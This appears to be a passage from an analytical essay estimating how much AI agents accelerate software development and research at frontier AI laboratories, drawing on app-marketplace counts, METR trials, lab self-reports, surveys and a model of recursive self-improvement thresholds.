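Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces because a release has little value if nobody uses it. Before agents spread, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Releases of new apps recovered modestly on Google's Play Store after years of decline, but did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

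Total use of new apps didn't rise as their number grew. The researchers added up the downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. These figures cover whole marketplaces, so they don't show which apps people made with agents or what would have happened without agents.

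The researchers also conclude that the new apps aren't giving people better matches for their needs, but this conclusion is too strong. If monthly releases double from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps reaching ten ratings still grows from 10,500 to 14,000. Some people could be switching to apps that suit them better without using more apps in total.

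The measured gain from agents is several times as much code, but only 14% to 65% more pull requests in most estimates and about 20% more releases. Total use of new apps has not visibly risen, though it may still catch up, since people take time to find new software. The marketplaces also leave out programs that companies write for themselves, which can be valuable with only a handful of users.

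## Which setting most resembles research at a frontier AI laboratory?

METR's second own-project trial most closely resembles everyday engineering at a frontier laboratory, a company that builds the most capable AI models. Its participants were experienced, worked on real projects and could use coding agents. Laboratories also do research, and lab tasks resemble the part of it in which people try to raise a score on a fixed measure. None of the experiments resembles the part in which people first have to work out what to try.

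### What people at a laboratory do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

Much of the engineering is debugging. Researchers investigate why a training run keeps failing or why a new model scores poorly on a test. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

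Experiments need a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. Researchers may therefore have to wait for free machines and then for their experiments to finish, though neither source gives typical waiting times.

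There are also no published figures for how laboratory staff divide their time among these activities. METR asked about this in a 2026 survey of technical workers but hasn't reported the answers. Without knowing what share of their time goes to coding, we can't use the formula that predicts how much a coding speedup shrinks when measured across a whole week's work.

### How the experiments compare with that work

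| Feature | Frontier laboratory | Lab tasks | Copilot rollouts | METR's own-project trials | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff expertise | High, in both programming and research | Students and freelancers to Google engineers | Junior to senior company developers | Experienced open-source developers | METR |
| Clarity of the goal | From exact targets to open questions | Complete specification | Ordinary mix of company work | Issues that developers defined in advance | Rollouts |
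| Automatic scoring | For some research | Usually tests that define success | Builds and tests, but no overall score | Tests plus a reviewer's judgement | Lab tasks, for scored research |
| Familiarity of the code | Mixed, with many new staff | Little or none | Mixed | Very high in the first trial | Rollouts |
| Review | Automated and human | None before the clock stops | Human | Human, often strict | Rollouts and METR |
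| Tool access | Newest models and agents | One tool or a fixed set | Optional code completion | Free choice, including agents in the second trial | METR's second trial |
| Waiting on compute | Potentially long | Very little | Not measured | Not counted as working time | None |

METR's developers are the best match for expertise, and those in the second trial had a median of ten years' experience. Google's engineers are a reasonable match too. But laboratories also hire people for their judgement about research, and none of the trials selected participants for that.

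Goals at a laboratory vary with seniority. Anthropic's examples are fixing a broken export button, finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and deciding what a team should build next quarter. Lab tasks are like fixing the export button. METR's tasks were often harder, but METR preferred short, predefined issues, which probably excluded the vaguest work. The rollouts had the widest range of goals because they covered whatever developers did in an ordinary week, although a count of pull requests doesn't measure how well developers chose their goals.

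The comparison is less clear for developers' familiarity with their code. Laboratories have large private codebases, which suggests that they resemble the old, complex projects in METR's first trial. But their staff numbers have grown very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. At those rates, if nobody left, half to two thirds of employees would have been there for less than a year. The developers in METR's first trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they probably needed much less help finding their way around the code than laboratory staff do.

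This suggests AI should help laboratory staff more than it helped METR's first group. But models have probably seen public open-source code in training, while a laboratory's private code may be new to them unless the company trains a model on it. So the effect of familiarity could be smaller than the difference in tenure suggests.

Code that many people share needs review, as it did at Microsoft and in METR's projects. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change before it can be merged. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A script for a single experiment probably gets less review, so a lab task may be a more realistic comparison for that kind of code.

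METR's second trial resembles work at a frontier laboratory more closely than the rollouts do, mainly because of the tools participants could use. The rollouts tested code completion from 2022 and 2023, while Anthropic's staff use agents and get new models before the public does. Participants in METR's second trial could also use agents. It is the most relevant trial, but its selection problems make it the least reliable. Those problems would probably be worse at a laboratory, where most people use AI heavily.

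METR and Google timed active work, so their trials wouldn't capture time a researcher spends waiting for an experiment to finish. That was a sensible way to measure programming, but even a precise result wouldn't show how fast research progresses when computing power is scarce.

### Research with a score to improve

Some AI research does look like a lab task. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

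These multiples measure how fast the finished code runs, not how quickly Claude wrote it. If the original code takes 100 minutes to run, a threefold improvement cuts that to 33 minutes and a 52-fold improvement to just under 2. To calculate a speed ratio like those from the earlier trials, we would need to know how long Claude took to match the human's fourfold improvement, which Anthropic doesn't report. Claude also works alone in this test, so the test doesn't measure how much it helps a researcher.

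Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup. A laboratory has presumably spent years optimizing its main training code. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. The comparison between models is more useful than the multiples, because all the models were run on the same test.

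In a more ambitious project, Anthropic asked agents to find a way for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Their score was the share they recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that produced a model scoring 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 cumulative hours of work, far more than the 80 hours two people would put in at 40 hours each. The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those the company sells.

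AI can do poorly even on tasks with a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues summarize recent evaluations by Anthropic and OpenAI, in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem but often failed complex debugging problems. Claude's success with the crashing training jobs may therefore not be typical.

It's unclear how much of a laboratory's research has a score like this. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up much of the work without having an original idea. But finding out what broke may require much more judgement than raising a score, so incremental work isn't always well specified.

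### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work with no fixed score. They took the central research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded what the agent wrote.

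One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate after deployment. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8.

The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

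The research itself was poor. The authors gave the personality paper 2 and the detection paper 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong acceptance. In the detection project, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could beat ordinary methods. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent ruled out all its approaches within the first 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction, although it had about 110 hours left.

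Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to five weaknesses:

- poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish;
- a lack of creative responses when an experiment turned out to be badly designed;
- failure to abandon unpromising approaches;
- poor use of time and money, with less than half the credit for AI models spent in each main run;
- a tendency to forget instructions, such as the page limit.

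The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human graders. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. When the researchers repeated the detection project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new run had most of the same problems, though it spent its entire credit in just over two days.

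Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents' instructions required a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had made no progress. No human researcher tried the same questions in six days, while the original authors had spent months on theirs.

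For our purposes, the biggest limitation is that the agents worked alone. A researcher who checked in after five hours could have told the agent to use better data or try another idea, then left it to do the engineering. AI could save that researcher a lot of time even if it can't write an acceptable paper without help. Kirgis and colleagues therefore give good evidence that open-ended research still needs people, but they don't estimate how much faster those people work with AI.

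Anthropic has some evidence on how well its models choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed each model the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

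The researcher had made a poor choice in all of these cases, which made the comparison easier for the models to win. In another 127 cases where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Weighted by the number of cases, the 64% and 20% average about 42%. The drop from 64% to 42% shows how much the result depends on which moments the company selected, but 42% isn't an estimate for ordinary research either, because nobody knows how often researchers take detours.

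### What laboratories say about their own productivity

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. The company says the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Human code review has also become a bottleneck there, an effect that was hard to detect in the Copilot rollouts.

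In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the extra work that people do only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

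The company also uses Claude to judge whether coding sessions succeed without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. People may have changed what they ask Claude to do in that time, and the judge may miss the same kinds of errors as the model it judges. The success rate also doesn't show whether a session was worth having.

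In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its overall research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Yet the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, reports no sustained doubling of progress.

These two findings are compatible, because a model can lead many projects without doubling the pace of research. Suppose the 26% used to take up 26% of people's research time and now takes none. If everything else takes as long as before, they can do 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as much work, well short of double. AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the real gain could be larger.

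OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September 2026, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Even if the claim is right, it covers only well-defined tasks and not the part of research on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did worst.

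In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. This suggests that staff find AI much more useful than before, but the figure measures computing use rather than what the company gains from it. It also doesn't show whether the share rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, since both are 100-fold increases.

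### Why surveys may give answers that are too high

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

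Extra tasks of little value could explain such a gap. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a website in 4 hours that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. If that is a tenth of the academic's working week and AI doesn't help with anything else, the average speedup is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

The academic could truthfully report working almost 4 times as fast, even if the website hardly matters. The same problem arises at Anthropic, where Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so it would be wrong to count it as four years saved from the company's normal research.

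Asking about value avoids this problem in principle, but people still have to imagine how their month would have gone without AI, and METR's early-2025 trial showed how far off such guesses can be. Two of the survey's value questions also produced clearly different answers, though METR expected them to be roughly equal.

METR examined seven people who reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could check public work for only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Seven extreme cases can't show that the typical answer is wrong, but they suggest that people give very high numbers with little support.

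The sample may also over-represent people who like AI. METR found many participants through its own contacts, GitHub and the social network X, and only about 2% of those it emailed took part. People who use AI a lot, or who have strong opinions about it, may have been more willing to complete a long survey. Participants who used AI more reported larger gains.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have given more realistic answers because they knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect of AI in the earlier trial. METR leans towards this explanation, but its staff may also have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report by Anthropic, again cites the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

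METR suggests that laboratories ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of other people's work. Managers might judge their teams' results more realistically than people judge their own, but they too have to guess what would have happened without AI.

### Why faster researchers may not mean faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours writing an experiment, waits 20 hours for it to run and spends an hour reading the results. AI cuts the writing to an hour. Her active work falls from 5 hours to 2, a speed ratio of 2.5, but the total time from start to finish falls only from 25 hours to 22, a ratio of 1.14.

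If plenty of computing power is available, a researcher who uses AI can run several experiments at once and complete up to 2.5 times as many. But if her team already uses all its machines, AI mostly lengthens the queue for them. Microsoft's developers didn't have this problem, because writing a pull request doesn't normally require large amounts of computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues model research effort as a combination of human labour, AI labour and computing power for experiments. A laboratory gains more from faster researchers if extra labour can substitute for extra experiments, for example if people can choose experiments more carefully or get more information from each one. A shortage of computing power then matters less.

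Cunningham and colleagues also show that, if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the share it spends on an input indicates how strongly its research effort depends on that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If we treat the rest as computing power and keep it fixed, a 1% increase in what researchers can do would raise total research effort by about 0.33%.

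For larger gains, the result depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. The table shows three possibilities, calculated from the one-third share.

| Gain for each researcher | Labour substitutes fairly well | Labour substitutes poorly | Labour can't substitute at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 times the research effort | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 4 times | 1.59 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 8 times | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

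In the first case, research effort grows by a factor of $g^{1/3}$, where $g$ is the gain for each researcher. The second uses the coding-share formula with shares of cost instead of time, so research effort could never exceed 1.5 times its original level. In the third, each unit of labour needs a fixed amount of computing power. Even if Anthropic's median estimate of a fourfold gain for each researcher is right, the company's research effort might therefore have risen by less than 60%.

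Nobody knows which column is most accurate. An earlier attempt to estimate how well labour and computing power substitute for each other was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The one-third share is also rough and may have changed as laboratories bought more chips.

Computing power isn't fixed, either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total computing power for AI grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a laboratory could use the skills measured in Anthropic's training-code test to halve that amount for its real experiments, it could run twice as many on the same machines. But AI agents need computing power too, so a laboratory that runs more of them may have less left for experiments.

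### Could the gains feed on themselves?

AI that helps build better AI could speed up research further, because the better model would help even more. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Their condition is

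$$\text{return to research} \times \text{gain in research effort per point} \times \text{response of capability to better algorithms} > 1$$

The return to research measures how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set the return to 1. They estimate the last term at 6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

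To see how close laboratories are to this threshold, the researchers assume that AI made engineers no faster in February 2025 and use Anthropic's self-reported fourfold gain for spring 2026. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Since $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold.

The true figure is probably lower. If the gain was twofold, the figure is about 4% per point. If a fourfold gain for each researcher multiplied research effort by only 1.59, as in the table's first column, it is about 3%. Research effort would have had to rise more than ninefold over those 16 points to average 15% per point.

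But an average can hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the last four points of a fourfold gain, each of those points raised it by about 19%, which would be above the threshold if research effort rose by the same amount. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other values unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%, below their estimate of 9%. I wouldn't treat this calculation as strong evidence for or against rapid acceleration.

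*Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay on the same question, argues that adding agents and computing power also adds friction and repetition, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Two of Cunningham and colleagues' coauthors, writing for METR (2026), are less confident about this kind of limit. They list bottlenecks that could stop an acceleration but say the evidence for each isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Research could also speed up considerably without passing the threshold, for example through a one-off doubling that didn't lead to another.

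### Has a laboratory run a randomized trial?

No published randomized trial appears to have measured how much AI helps research staff at a frontier laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues still want data from a randomized trial of the benefit from more capable models, and their plans for future work include field experiments inside laboratories.

Some published trials come close to this setting. Google builds frontier models, so Johnston and Tang's trial of build repairs there presumably included some people who work on AI, but the paper has no separate result for them. Shen and Tamkin's paper has a coauthor from Anthropic, but their experiment didn't study the company's staff.

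A laboratory could run a useful trial without taking AI away from anyone. When it has a new model for internal use, it could stagger the rollout, giving half of its teams access a few weeks before the rest. Managers who didn't know which teams had the new model could then rate the value of each team's results. This would measure the benefit of the newer model over the older one, which the threshold calculation requires. But a few weeks may be too short for research to produce clear results, and the company might be reluctant to keep its best model from half of its researchers.

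To find out how much computing power limits progress, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. They acknowledge that this would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, but this would again rely on guesses.
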